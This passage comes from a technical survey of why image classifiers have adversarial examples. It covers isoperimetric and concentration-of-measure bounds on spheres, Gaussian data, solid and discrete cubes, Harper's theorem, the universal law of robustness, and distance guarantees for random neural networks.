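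Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on training sets of different sizes. At several points during training they measured the error rate on a million samples and the average distance to the nearest error that the search found. They compared this distance with the theoretical optimum for a cap, which is roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√n.

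All three designs came close to the optimum, so rearranging their errors could not have moved the errors much farther away. A few networks appeared to exceed the optimum slightly because the measurements were noisy and the search does not always find the nearest error.

This comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, whose error rates were too small to measure, and the first network seems to have been further from the optimum. It made no errors on 10 million samples from the inner sphere, so its error rate there was very probably below 3 in 10 million. A cap of that size would be 0.22 from a typical point, but the measured distance was 0.18. A cap at distance 0.18 would have a probability of about 3 in 100,000 and would have produced about 300 errors in the test. The isoperimetric bound therefore explains most of this vulnerability, but the network's errors were closer to typical points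 than the bound requires.

One of the three designs can be analysed exactly. Its hidden neurons square their inputs, and after a rotation of the coordinates its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

The network is perfect if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients ended up in this range and the network had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, most did not. Gilmer and colleagues report 325 wrong coefficients with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in one place, and 394 wrong coefficients with a rate of 10⁻¹¹ in another. A network with so many wrong coefficients is still almost always right because a random point has a small component in every direction, so the coefficients that are too large and too small average out. But an attacker can move the point towards a direction where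 the coefficient is wrong.

Perfect solutions were also unstable under training. When the researchers started a network from one and continued training, its average loss fell but its worst-case loss rose sharply, and attacks succeeded again after 1,000 steps.

### From Gaussian points to the solid cube

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the solid cube is a more natural space for images than a sphere. It has no single best shape, because the set that expands least depends on both its volume and the distance. Shafahi and colleagues avoid this problem by borrowing the Gaussian inequality:

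1. Take a Gaussian point with s = 1 and replace each coordinate z by Φ(z). The new point is uniformly distributed in the solid cube.
2. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), about 0.399. The map therefore multiplies every Euclidean distance by at most 0.399.
3. Trace the error region in the cube back to the Gaussian points that land in it. These also have a probability of 1%, so their expansion by 2.33 covers half of the Gaussian points.
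4. Map that expansion into the cube. It covers half of the cube, and every point in it is within 0.399 × 2.33 = 0.93 of an error.

In general, expanding a set of volume Φ(a) by a distance r gives a set of volume at least Φ(a + √(2π)·r). This bound does not depend on the number of coordinates, n. With an error rate of 1%, at least half of all uniformly random inputs are within 0.93 of an error, whether n is 3,072 or 150,528. The typical distance between two random inputs is 22.6 for the smaller n and 158 for the larger.

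The bound is close to, but not quite, the best possible. A half-space that cuts off 1% of the cube across its main diagonal is about 0.67 from a typical point, so the best possible bound for a 1% error rate lies between 0.67 and 0.93.

For other norms, the guarantee depends on how a perturbation's size in the chosen norm compares with its Euclidean length. The table applies Shafahi and colleagues' inequalities to uniformly random inputs with n = 3,072 and an error rate of 1%.

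| Measure of change | Half of all inputs are within | Customary budget | Share guaranteed to be within that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 117 coordinates | none | – |
| p = 1 | 51 | 12 | 3.7% |
| p = 2 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 14% |
| p = ∞ | 0.93 | 8/255 | 1.2% |

The p = 0 result needs a separate inequality, which resembles the one for strings of bits. For p = ∞ the guarantee is useless in practice, because it allows every coordinate to change by 0.93, which is enough to turn almost any image into almost any other. A better proof would not help. If a classifier errs only when the first coordinate is below 0.01, its error rate is 1%, but for half of all inputs that coordinate must change by at least 0.49 to produce an error.

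Shafahi and colleagues remark that the guarantees for p = ∞ are much stronger on the sphere, but the difference is largely due to scale. On a sphere of radius 1 with n = 3,072, a cap covering 1% of the sphere can begin where one coordinate exceeds 0.042. This value is small in absolute terms but more than twice the size of a typical coordinate on this sphere, which is about 0.018.

Even for Euclidean distance, the theorem leaves much of the observed vulnerability unexplained. Paiton and colleagues found that a change of length 0.1 altered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's classification of nearly half the images they tested. If photographs were uniformly distributed in the cube, an error rate of 5% would guarantee only that the typical distance was below 0.66, which is more than six times the length of that change.

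### Classes that fill only part of the cube

Photographs are not uniformly distributed over the cube, so Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for nonuniform distributions. Suppose the classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube, and the density of that class's images is never more than U times the uniform density. The rest of the cube then has volume at least one half, so the points farther than r from it have volume at most Φ(−√(2π)·r). Therefore, at most a fraction U·Φ(−√(2π)·r) of the class's images can be both correctly classified and farther than r from the boundary. This result does not depend on the classifier making errors on unaltered images, because a change of prediction counts as a success.

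(The paper also gives a simplified formula containing exp(−2πr²). The standard estimate for a Gaussian tail gives exp(−πr²), so the simplified formula claims too much.)

The theorem's weakness is that U can be enormous. At r = 0.5 the guarantee disappears once U exceeds 9.5. At r = 10 it holds until U reaches about 10¹³⁸, but a class spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.9 already has U = 10¹⁴⁰. In that simple case one could apply the theorem to the smaller cube instead. Nobody knows the right region for photographs, which surely occupy a much smaller part of the original cube than this class does.

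A thought experiment in the same paper shows that adding coordinates does not by itself make classifiers easier to fool. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of coordinates and doubles the image's Euclidean length. Shafahi and colleagues prove that the smallest change guaranteed to fool every classifier, for a given share of images, also exactly doubles, so it stays the same relative to the size of the image. The extra coordinates are copies of old ones, so U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the higher dimension. The isoperimetric argument is strong only if the distribution spreads out in many independent directions.

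### When the best shape is unknown

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) uses concentration of measure to avoid finding the set that expands least, which is hard in most spaces. For any distance b, let α(b) be the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set with probability at least 1/2. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

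The longer version of *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* proves this by contradiction. Suppose at most half the inputs were within b of an error. The rest would be farther than b from every error and make up at least half the space, so their b-expansion would leave out at most α(b). The error region is larger than α(b), so some error would lie within b of one of these inputs, which is a contradiction. A second expansion, starting from the half already covered, reaches nearly all the remaining inputs.

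This proof works with any upper bound on α, including bounds derived without knowing the optimal shape. It therefore covers spheres, Gaussian data, the solid cube and less familiar spaces such as sets of permutations. If distance is the number of coordinates changed, it also covers every distribution with independent coordinates, and an attacker has to change a number of coordinates proportional to √n. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are worse than those from exact isoperimetric inequalities. They leave open whether the space of natural images is concentrated. The result for independent coordinates does not apply to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

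### Images generated from Gaussian codes

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) bring the theorems closer to photographs by assuming that a smooth process generates the images from Gaussian random numbers. Image generators of the time worked this way, turning a list of perhaps 100 random numbers, called a code, into a picture. The paper applies the Gaussian inequality to the codes and carries the result over to the images.

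Suppose that changing a code by a distance t never changes the image by more than Lt. If no class has a probability above one half, the share of images within a distance r of another predicted class is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−r²/(2L²)).

At r = 2L this is 83%. The exact form of the theorem gives smaller distances when there are more classes. Half of the images are within 0.67L of the boundary with two equally likely classes, and within 0.36L with ten. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as the codes, their average length is about the square root of the number of code entries, so the boundary is close relative to that length when the codes have many entries and L is small.

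In this theorem the altered image must come from the generator, so it should still look like a plausible picture. Without that restriction, an attack may find a shorter change. Fawzi and colleagues show how to limit this difference by modifying any classifier so that it first replaces an input with the nearest image the generator can produce. The shortest unrestricted change is then at least half as long as the shortest change within the generated images, and the classifier's accuracy on those images stays the same.

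The most robust classifiers have boundaries that are flat in the space of codes, although they can be highly curved in the space of images. A classifier whose classes alternate like the squares of a chessboard is much easier to fool. The theorem also implies that if two classifiers agree on almost all images, most images have a small change that alters both predictions.

Like the version for uneven distributions in the cube, this result is about changes of prediction and holds even for a classifier that makes no mistakes. If photographs came from a smooth generator with long codes, it would therefore hold for a person too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if only large changes can fool human vision, no smooth generator with very long codes can describe natural images. With codes of 100 numbers, the bounds did not conflict with human robustness, because they were large and well above the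 distances that attacks found on CIFAR-10.

### What the argument needs

The error-region version of the theorem applies only when the error rate is nonzero. It is therefore consistent with the perfect network on the two spheres having no adversarial examples, since an empty error region stays empty when expanded. But a very small error rate gives surprisingly little protection against adversarial examples. The table gives the distance from the error region within which, according to the theorems, at least half of all inputs lie.

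| Error rate | Gaussian data, in units of s | Sphere of radius 1, n = 500 | Solid cube, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9.26 | 0.41 | 3.70 |

Doubling the distance guaranteed at an error rate of 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000, and no image classifier in this literature is close to that rate on photographs.

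A result that counts changes of prediction doesn't require the classifier to make errors, but it may not reveal a flaw in the classifier. Suppose the inputs are uniform in the solid cube and the true label is "bright" if the coordinates average more than one half. Half of all inputs are within about 0.19 of the true boundary, because the average brightness of random noise is very close to one half. A perfect classifier also changes its prediction at this boundary, and that change is correct.

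The same example creates a difficulty for the error-region version, because the nearby error may be an input whose true label has changed while the prediction stayed the same. An error guaranteed to lie within 0.93 of the original may not look like it to a person, or even belong to the same class. A general theorem about norms cannot rule out a change of class, although Gilmer and colleagues' spheres do so by construction.

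The distribution matters even more. If Gaussian data have a different standard deviation in each direction, the errors are best placed at the far end of the widest direction, and the guaranteed distance is 2.33 times the largest standard deviation. Stretching one direction tenfold makes the guarantee ten times weaker, however many other directions there are. Natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, so a theorem for evenly spread data may greatly understate how robust an image classifier could be.

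The theorems concern typical inputs. At an error rate of 1%, up to half of all inputs may be farther from an error than the listed distance, and the theorem gives no bound for any particular photograph. It also gives no method for finding the nearby error, and Shafahi and colleagues note that searching for it could be computationally hard. They also consider a classifier that may answer "don't know". It can avoid wrong answers by leaving most of the cube unlabelled, but an attacker can then push images into the unlabelled region.

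### Why a smooth fit needs more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, use the same geometry to determine how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant. The certified distance is the margin divided by this constant, so a smaller constant gives a larger certified distance for the same margin.

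A model generally needs only about as many parameters as training examples to fit the data. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, the universal law of robustness, shows that a smooth fit to M examples with n coordinates each needs about M·n parameters. For the MNIST training set, which has 60,000 images with 784 coordinates each, that is about 47 million parameters instead of about 60,000.

More precisely, let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. If a model's mean squared error on the training data is at least ε below σ², then with high probability

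Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) · √(Mn/P),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The output depends smoothly on the parameters, and none of the parameters is extremely large.
- The inputs are independent samples from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of a moderate number of such distributions. Isoperimetry here means that any function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−nt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.
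- The labels contain noise, so σ² is greater than zero.

Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere or in a cube satisfy the second condition with a moderate c if the inputs are scaled to a typical length of about 1.

A simplified version of the proof uses random labels of +1 and −1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. The inputs where it equals +1 and those where it equals −1 are at least 2/L apart. In a concentrated space two sets that far apart cannot both be large, so one of them has a probability of at most about exp(−n/L²). Roughly half the training examples must fall in that set for the function to fit them, so the chance that it fits all M labels is about exp(−Mn/L²) or less. A model with P parameters can produce about e^P functions that differ noticeably from one another. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about

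exp(P − Mn/L²),

which is negligible unless L is at least about √(Mn/P).

This rate is essentially the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit by placing a gentle bump of the right height around each training point. The bumps do not overlap because random points in high dimensions are far apart. The construction stores n + 1 numbers per example, for the point and its label. Projecting the inputs to fewer dimensions first covers the intermediate cases.

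A large Lipschitz constant means only that the output is steep somewhere, possibly far from any photograph, so the universal law of robustness does not show that the decision boundary is near typical inputs. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) describes a newer result by von Berg and colleagues that bounds the distance to the boundary. If a classifier fits M examples and comes from a finite collection of about e^P classifiers, with P at least M, the average distance from an input to its decision boundary is at most of order P/(M√n). Keeping that distance constant as n grows would require P to be at least of order M√n, which is fewer parameters than M·n but still far more than M.

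The factor n comes from assuming isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop that assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, and Peter gives their bound for inputs from any bounded region as roughly ε√(M/P), without the factor n. He also shows that a weaker form of concentration gives the same rate if the model is not too large for the number of examples, and that the training inputs need not be independent.

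Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with published experiments on MNIST, and called the comparison highly speculative. Robust accuracy in those experiments rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. They replaced the 784 coordinates with an effective dimension of between 15 and 150, because real digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, and predicted 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet they predicted 10 to 100 billion, while networks trained for robustness at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because the networks were too small.

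The MNIST figures agree only loosely with the law, and the free choice of effective dimension makes agreement easier. Peter proves his bounds with explicit constants, which he did not try to optimise, and these give no support at this scale. With 60,000 examples and 784 coordinates, the bounds force the Lipschitz constant above 1 only for models with fewer than about 50 parameters. The law describes how the number of parameters needed for robustness grows with M and n, but the actual number for an image classifier remains a guess.

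A large model is also not guaranteed to be robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random features models, which stay non-robust however many parameters they have. A large model is not always necessary for robustness either, because the law applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels. Stopping training before that point avoids the law, and Bubeck and Sellke point to experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

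## Isoperimetric theorems for the discrete cube

In the solid cube, no single shape always expands least, so the exact Euclidean bound is unknown, but in the discrete cube the shape that expands least is known exactly. The discrete cube consists of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, which are the corners of the solid cube. Two strings are neighbours if they differ in one bit, and the distance between any two strings is the number of bits in which they differ, which is the p = 0 size of the change. All strings are equally likely.

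### Harper's theorem

A Hamming ball is the set of all strings within a given number of flips of one central string. If the centre is the string of all zeros, the ball of radius k contains every string with at most k ones. Harper proved in 1966 that no set of the same size as a Hamming ball has a smaller expansion.

If the size falls between those of two balls, the best set is a ball plus part of the next layer. *Vertex-isoperimetric stability in the hypercube* (Przykucki and Roberts, 2019) states the general theorem using a list of all strings, ordered from fewest ones to most. Within each layer, strings whose ones appear earlier come first. Among all sets of m strings, the first m on this list have the smallest expansion by one flip. That expansion is also an unbroken run from the start of the list, so the theorem extends to any number of flips.

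A string has at most k ones exactly when its coordinates sum to at most k, so a hyperplane perpendicular to the cube's main diagonal separates the Hamming ball from the other strings. For this reason, *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes* (2018) treats Harper's theorem as a discrete analogue of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, in which half-spaces expand least.

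With three bits, the ball {000, 100, 010, 001} expands to seven strings, all except 111. The slice {000, 100, 010, 110}, which contains every string whose third bit is 0, also has four members but expands to all eight strings.

### A proof by compression

The lecture notes *Isoperimetric inequalities* prove Harper's theorem by rearranging an arbitrary set, step by step, until it becomes a run from the start of the list:

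1. Choose a bit, and split the cube into the half where that bit is 0 and the half where it is 1.
2. In each half, replace the set's strings with the same number of strings from the start of that half's own list.
3. Repeat with the other bits until nothing changes.

No compression step can enlarge the expansion. Within one half, the expansion consists of the strings reached from members in the same half and the strings directly opposite members in the other half. After compression, both groups are runs from the start of the same list, so their union is just the larger one. Before compression, the two groups together covered at least as many strings if the theorem holds for cubes with one bit fewer, so the proof works by induction on the number of bits.

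The four three-bit strings with an even number of ones, 000, 011, 101 and 110, expand to the whole cube. Compression on the first bit treats the two halves of the cube separately. The list for the half starting with 0 begins 000, 010, so 010 replaces 011. The list for the other half begins 100, 110, so 100 replaces 101. The result is the slice {000, 010, 100, 110}, which further compression leaves unchanged although it still expands to all eight strings. Replacing 110 with its opposite, 001, gives the ball, which expands to seven strings. The notes show that whenever compression stops like this, the set contains exactly half of all strings and one such swap completes the proof.

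A set's vertex boundary consists of the strings outside it that are one flip away. Keevash and Long (2018), in *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube*, proved that when a set has exactly the size of a ball, only balls reach the minimum vertex boundary. They also proved a stability result, that the set must be nearly a ball if its boundary exceeds the minimum by a proportion less than a small multiple of 1/n. The margin cannot be much wider. The set defined by a majority vote that ignores two of n = 10,001 bits has a boundary only one part in 10,001 above the minimum, yet it differs from every ball of the same size on at least 0.4% of all strings. Przykucki and Roberts independently proved a stability result for much smaller sets.

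### The number of flips to an error

Diochnos and colleagues apply Harper's theorem to a classifier's error region. The region's expansion by r bit flips is at least as large as that of a Hamming ball with the same probability, so the ball's growth gives a lower bound on the region's growth.

The number of ones in a random string has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, and for large n its distribution is close to a Gaussian. A ball around the string of all zeros therefore has probability μ if its radius is about

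n/2 + Φ⁻¹(μ) · √n/2.

Each flip adds 1 to the radius. Raising the probability from μ to μ′ takes about

r ≈ (√n/2) · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ))

flips. For μ = 0.01 and μ′ = 0.5, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are −2.326 and 0, so r is 1.163√n, which Diochnos and colleagues round up to 1.17√n.

With n = 10,000, a random string has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The ball that contains 1% of all strings reaches up to about 4,883 ones. Extending its radius by 117, to 5,000 ones, makes it contain half of all strings. So for any classifier and task with an error rate of 1%, at least half of all inputs are within 117 flips of an error, and 99% are within about 233. By comparison, two random strings typically differ in 5,000 bits.

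The table gives the bounds of Diochnos and colleagues for a classifier with an error rate of 1%.

| Quantity | Calculated for n = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 | Limit for large n | Proved for every n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips that put half of all inputs in reach of an error | about 1.17√n | below 1.17√n | below 1.52√n |
| Flips that put 99% in reach | about 2.34√n | below 2.34√n | below 3.04√n |
| Average distance to an error | about 1.17√n | below 1.17√n | below 1.53√n |

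The last column is larger because it replaces the Gaussian approximation with Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder limit on the tails that holds for every n. It gives √(−n ln μ / 2) flips for reaching half of all inputs. (The paper's formula for the average distance at large n has lost a minus sign in front of Φ⁻¹(μ). With the sign restored, it gives 1.169√n.)

The bound grows as √n, so it becomes a smaller share of the string as n increases. At an error rate of 1%, an attacker who can flip about 12% of the bits can reach an error from half of all inputs when n = 100. The share of bits needed falls to about 1.2% when n = 10,000 and 0.12% when n is a million.

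### Images with more than two levels per coordinate

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, extend the argument to images whose coordinates can take any finite number of levels. They count changes of prediction instead of errors, and the distance between two images is the number of coordinates that differ. For any class that contains at most half of all possible images and any c > 0, less than a fraction

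2 · exp(−2c²)

of its images keep their label under every change to 2 + c√n coordinates. For n = 3,072 and c = 1.63, this means that some change to at most 92 coordinates alters the label of more than 99% of the class.

Dai and Gifford also show that √n is the right rate, using a classifier that compares the sum of all the coordinates with its midpoint. In one of its two classes, at least a fraction 1 − 4c of the inputs keep their label under any change to c√n − 2 coordinates. The constants in their lower and upper bounds are far apart. When n = 3,072, the bounds on how many coordinate changes half of a class can be made robust to are 4 and 48. For images with only two levels per coordinate, Harper's theorem gives the exact maximum, which is about 19.

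The theorem also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine someone who labels images on a screen and leaves any image that looks like static unlabelled. If at least half of all possible images are unlabelled, changing at most 92 coordinates would turn more than 99% of the labelled images into unlabelled ones. Clean photographs could still all be far from the boundary, because they make up a tiny share of the images that a person would label. Each photograph has an enormous number of noisy versions that are barely recognisable, and a few more changes can make those unrecognisable.

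### Four ways to split the cube in half

Four simple classifiers show how much the distance to the boundary can vary when each class contains half of all strings, or very nearly half:

- Majority vote returns the more common bit.
- A single-bit classifier returns the value of one chosen bit and ignores the others.
- Parity returns 1 if the number of ones is odd, and 0 otherwise.
- A random labelling tosses a coin once for every string and keeps the result.

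The table compares them for n = 10,001, an odd number, so that a majority vote cannot tie.

| Classifier | Mean distance to the other class | Strings next to the other class | Neighbouring pairs with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | about 40 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Single bit | 1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| Parity | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Random labelling | about 1 | practically 100% | about 50% |

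To reverse a majority vote among n bits, an attacker must flip just over half as many bits as the difference between the numbers of ones and zeros. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, calculate that a particular bit decides the vote with probability about √(2/(πn)), which is the probability that the other n − 1 bits are evenly split. Adding this probability over all n bits gives a mean difference of about √(2n/π), so the attacker must flip about 0.4√n bits on average.

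No classifier that splits the cube evenly has a greater mean distance from inputs to the decision boundary than majority vote. Both of its classes are Hamming balls, one centred on the all-zeros string and the other on the all-ones string. By Harper's theorem, no set of the same size has fewer points within any given distance of it than either class.

Flipping the chosen bit always changes the single-bit classifier's label, and flipping any bit changes the parity label. In a random labelling, a string is more than one flip from the other class only if all n of its neighbours share its label, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The cube has 2ⁿ strings, so on average only one is that far away.

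### Two meanings of a small boundary

The single-bit classifier is the worst possible by distance, but it has the smallest possible edge boundary, which is the number of neighbouring pairs of strings with different labels. The vertex boundary counts strings instead of pairs. *Edge-isoperimetric inequalities and influences* explains that Hamming balls have the smallest vertex boundary, while subcubes, the sets obtained by fixing some of the bits, have the smallest edge boundary.

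In the three-bit cube, the ball of four strings has three neighbours outside it, and the slice has four. But six neighbouring pairs connect the ball to the other strings, and only four connect the slice to them. *On Sharp Isoperimetric Inequalities on the Hypercube* (Beltran, Ivanisvili and Madrid, 2023) gives the classical inequality, which shows that any even split of the n-bit cube must give different labels to at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ neighbouring pairs, or one pair in n. The single-bit classifier attains this minimum, because only the pairs that differ in the chosen bit have different labels. Majority vote has about 80 times as many such pairs when n = 10,001, but they involve only a small fraction of the strings, each of which has about 5,000 neighbours in the other class. With the single-bit classifier, every string has exactly one neighbour in the other class.

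The edge boundary determines how often a random flip changes the label, and the distance to the boundary determines how many flips an attacker needs. One random flip changes the single-bit classifier's answer with probability 1 in 10,001, and majority vote's with probability 1 in 125. If noise flips every bit independently with 1% probability, the single-bit answer changes 1% of the time and the majority answer about 6%. The single-bit classifier is therefore more stable under random noise, although an attacker can always change its answer with one flip. Majority vote's answer usually stays the same too, even though the noise flips about 100 bits and an attacker needs only 40 flips on average.

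If a classifier splits the cube evenly, the share of strings next to the other class and the number of neighbouring pairs with different labels, divided by the number of strings in the cube, cannot both be small. Margulis proved in 1974 that their product is never below a fixed constant. The product is 0.64 for majority vote, 0.5 for a single bit and n/2 for parity. *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler* (Eldan, Kindler and colleagues, 2022) gives an elementary proof of this inequality and of a stronger one by Talagrand, which sets a lower bound on the average square root of the number of single flips that change a string's label. For n = 10,001, that average is 1.13 for majority vote, 1 for a single bit and about 100 for parity.

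Beltran and colleagues prove a version with explicit constants. If a class contains half the cube and only 1% of it lies next to the other class, the number of differing pairs must be at least 26 times the minimum. *Concentration on the Boolean hypercube via pathwise stochastic analysis* (2019) proves that if the number of differing pairs is within a constant factor of the minimum, a constant share of the strings in the class are one flip from a change of label.

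### A ceiling for all classifiers

Harper's theorem gives an upper bound on robustness for uniformly random bit strings, but it gives no lower bound above one flip for correctly classified strings. A particular network's errors may be much closer than the upper bound.

For example, suppose a classifier errs exactly when seven particular bits are all 1. Its error rate is 1/128, or 0.8%. On average, 3.5 of those bits are 0 in a random string, so the mean distance to the nearest error is 3.5 flips, regardless of the string's length. If the same number of errors formed a Hamming ball, the mean distance would be 121 flips for n = 10,000. The two classifiers have the same accuracy, and the theorem gives the same upper bound on distance for both.

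Like the theorems for continuous inputs, Harper's theorem concerns typical inputs and gives no method for finding the nearby error. An atypical input can be much farther from an error. For example, if the errors are the 10,000-bit strings with at most 4,883 ones, the string of all ones is 5,117 flips from the nearest error. Finding an error by trying every combination of 117 flips would take about 10²⁷⁵ attempts, and Diochnos and colleagues leave open whether an efficient attack can match their bounds.

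## Proofs about random and simply trained networks

Isoperimetric theorems set only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. To find out where a network's boundary usually lies, researchers fix an input, draw every weight at random from a Gaussian distribution, and calculate how likely the boundary is to fall within a given distance of the input. The result holds for most networks of a given design but may fail for a particular one. Since training changes the weights, other researchers analyse networks trained on artificial data simple enough to allow a proof.

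### Random networks on strings of bits

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied random ReLU networks that classify n-bit strings by the sign of a single score. In a very wide layer, each neuron's input is a sum of many small independent terms, so the scores of any two strings follow a joint Gaussian distribution. This Gaussian-process approximation is exact only at infinite width. It replaces the whole network with one function, the correlation between the scores of two strings that differ in h bits. Without biases (the constants added to each neuron's input), that correlation is about 1 − 2h/n when h is much smaller than n. With biases it falls more slowly, which makes the distances below larger.

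Scale the scores to have standard deviation 1, and suppose that a string x has score z > 0. The expected number of differently labelled strings near x then follows in four steps:

1. The score of a string h flips away is Gaussian, with mean close to z and standard deviation about 2√(h/n).
2. That score is negative with probability about Φ(−(z/2)·√(n/h)).
3. Multiplying this probability by the number of strings exactly h flips away gives the expected number that have the other label.
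4. For large n, the expected number is close to zero while h is below (z/2)·√(n/ln n), and enormous once h is above it.

The average size of z is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the average distance to the nearest differently labelled string is at least

√(n/(2π ln n)).

The proof supports a lower bound on the distance more strongly than an exact value. If the expected number of such strings is near zero, they almost certainly don't exist, but a large expected number could come from a few networks that have very many of them.

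De Palma and colleagues also give a quicker heuristic. One flip changes the score by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation 2/√n, and the best of n such flips lowers it by about √(2 ln n) standard deviations. If every flip were as good as the best, a score of 1 would reach zero after √(n/(8 ln n)) flips. The heuristic assumes too large an effect for the later flips, but it also starts from a score of 1 instead of 0.80. These errors partly cancel, and its constant of 0.354 is close to the theorem's 0.399.

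For n = 10,000 the theorem gives about 13 flips. A majority vote, the best even split of the cube, averages √(n/(2π)), or 40, which is larger by a factor of √(ln n), about 3 here. The factor arises because Gaussian weights are unequal, so an attacker can flip the most influential bits, whereas a majority vote gives every bit the same weight. A random linear classifier with Gaussian weights has the same average distance as the random network.

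Random flips are far less effective than chosen ones. If their effects were independent, h random flips would change the score by about 2√(h/n), which reaches 1 at h = n/4. De Palma and colleagues prove that the average number of random flips needed to change the classification grows at least in proportion to n, and in their simulations it was 0.33n. For n = 10,000, this is about 3,300 random flips, compared with 13 chosen ones. If a coin toss determined each string's label, it would take two random flips on average, or one chosen flip.

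Other activation functions give the same growth with n, but the constant may differ. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the constant in the nearest-string formula can shrink exponentially with the number of layers.

The simulations used 1,000 random networks for each string length n, each with two hidden layers of n neurons. A greedy search repeatedly flipped whichever bit moved the score most towards zero until the label changed. For strings of 50, 100 and 150 bits, an exhaustive search gave a similar spread of distances to the greedy search. The fitted constant was 0.405, within 1.5% of the theorem's value, and the formula worked from about n = 100. Distances at that length are still tiny, and the exhaustive search found that 38% of 100-bit strings were a single flip from the other class.

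### The same networks after training on digits

A theorem about random weights doesn't necessarily hold after training, because a network can learn to classify inputs by a single bit, and flipping that bit always changes the output. De Palma and colleagues expected training on noisy data to preserve larger distances, and tested this on MNIST digits. They converted each digit to 784 black or white pixels and trained 400 networks to tell odd digits from even ones, with an average test accuracy of 98.8%.

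On random strings, the trained networks stayed close to the theorem's prediction of 4.33 flips. In a separate set of 20 networks, correctly classified test digits were farther from the boundary, at 10.47 flips on average, while misclassified ones averaged 2.30. These figures come from a greedy search, so the true distances may be somewhat smaller. The results suggest that training on this task pushes the boundary away from the digits and leaves it roughly unchanged elsewhere, but the experiment covers only one easy task and one network design.

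### Continuous inputs in each norm

In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021), the same researchers turned to inputs whose coordinates vary continuously. They allow almost any combination of convolutional and fully connected layers, pooling and skip connections, again in the limit of infinite width. For a fixed input x and a fully connected network, they prove that a boundary lies within distance r of x, measured by the sum of absolute changes, with probability at most δ whenever

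r ≤ δ · ‖x‖₂ · √π / (12√(ln 4n) + 8 ln n · √(ln 2n) + 2√π).

The proof compares the score at x with the most the score could change within distance r of x. The boundary can be that close only if the magnitude of the score at x is no greater than this maximum change. Since the score is Gaussian, the probability of a score this small grows in proportion to r.

Bounds for the other norms follow from the general inequalities between norms. The table lists these bounds for inputs whose coordinates are of order 1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

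| Measure of change | Size of the input | Distance to the boundary is at least | Share of the input's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | n | √n | 1/√n |
| p = 2 | √n | 1 | 1/√n |
| p = ∞ | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n |

The theorem does not cover p = 0. But if every coordinate stays between 0 and 1, changing k coordinates moves the input by at most k in ℓ1 distance, so the p = 1 bound implies that an attacker must change about √n coordinates. This matches the result for bits up to logarithmic factors.

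The guaranteed distances are very small. A uniformly random image with n = 3,072 has Euclidean length 32. With 90% probability, its p = 1 distance from the boundary is at least 0.025, or about six grey levels in a single coordinate, whereas the customary budget is 12. De Palma and colleagues say that their constant is not sharp. For a random linear classifier, the median p = 1 distance for this image would be about 6 without pixel limits, roughly fifty times the distance that the theorem guarantees with 50% probability.

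A separate bound covers movement in one direction chosen in advance. With 90% probability, the input can move 6% of its length in that direction without reaching a boundary, however large n is.

In attacks on random residual networks (networks with skip connections), the distances grew at rates consistent with those in the table. De Palma and colleagues then trained the same design on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training hardly changed the distances for real digits, but it cut those for CIFAR-10 images to about a third. The CIFAR-10 networks were also 16.3 percentage points more accurate on training images than on test images, and De Palma and colleagues suggest that these networks may have relied on noise-like signals. The guarantee extends to one kind of trained network, drawn by Bayesian inference from all the networks consistent with the training labels. This extension assumes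 that the true labels come from a random network of the same design, which there is no reason to expect for photographs.

### Why random networks have adversarial examples

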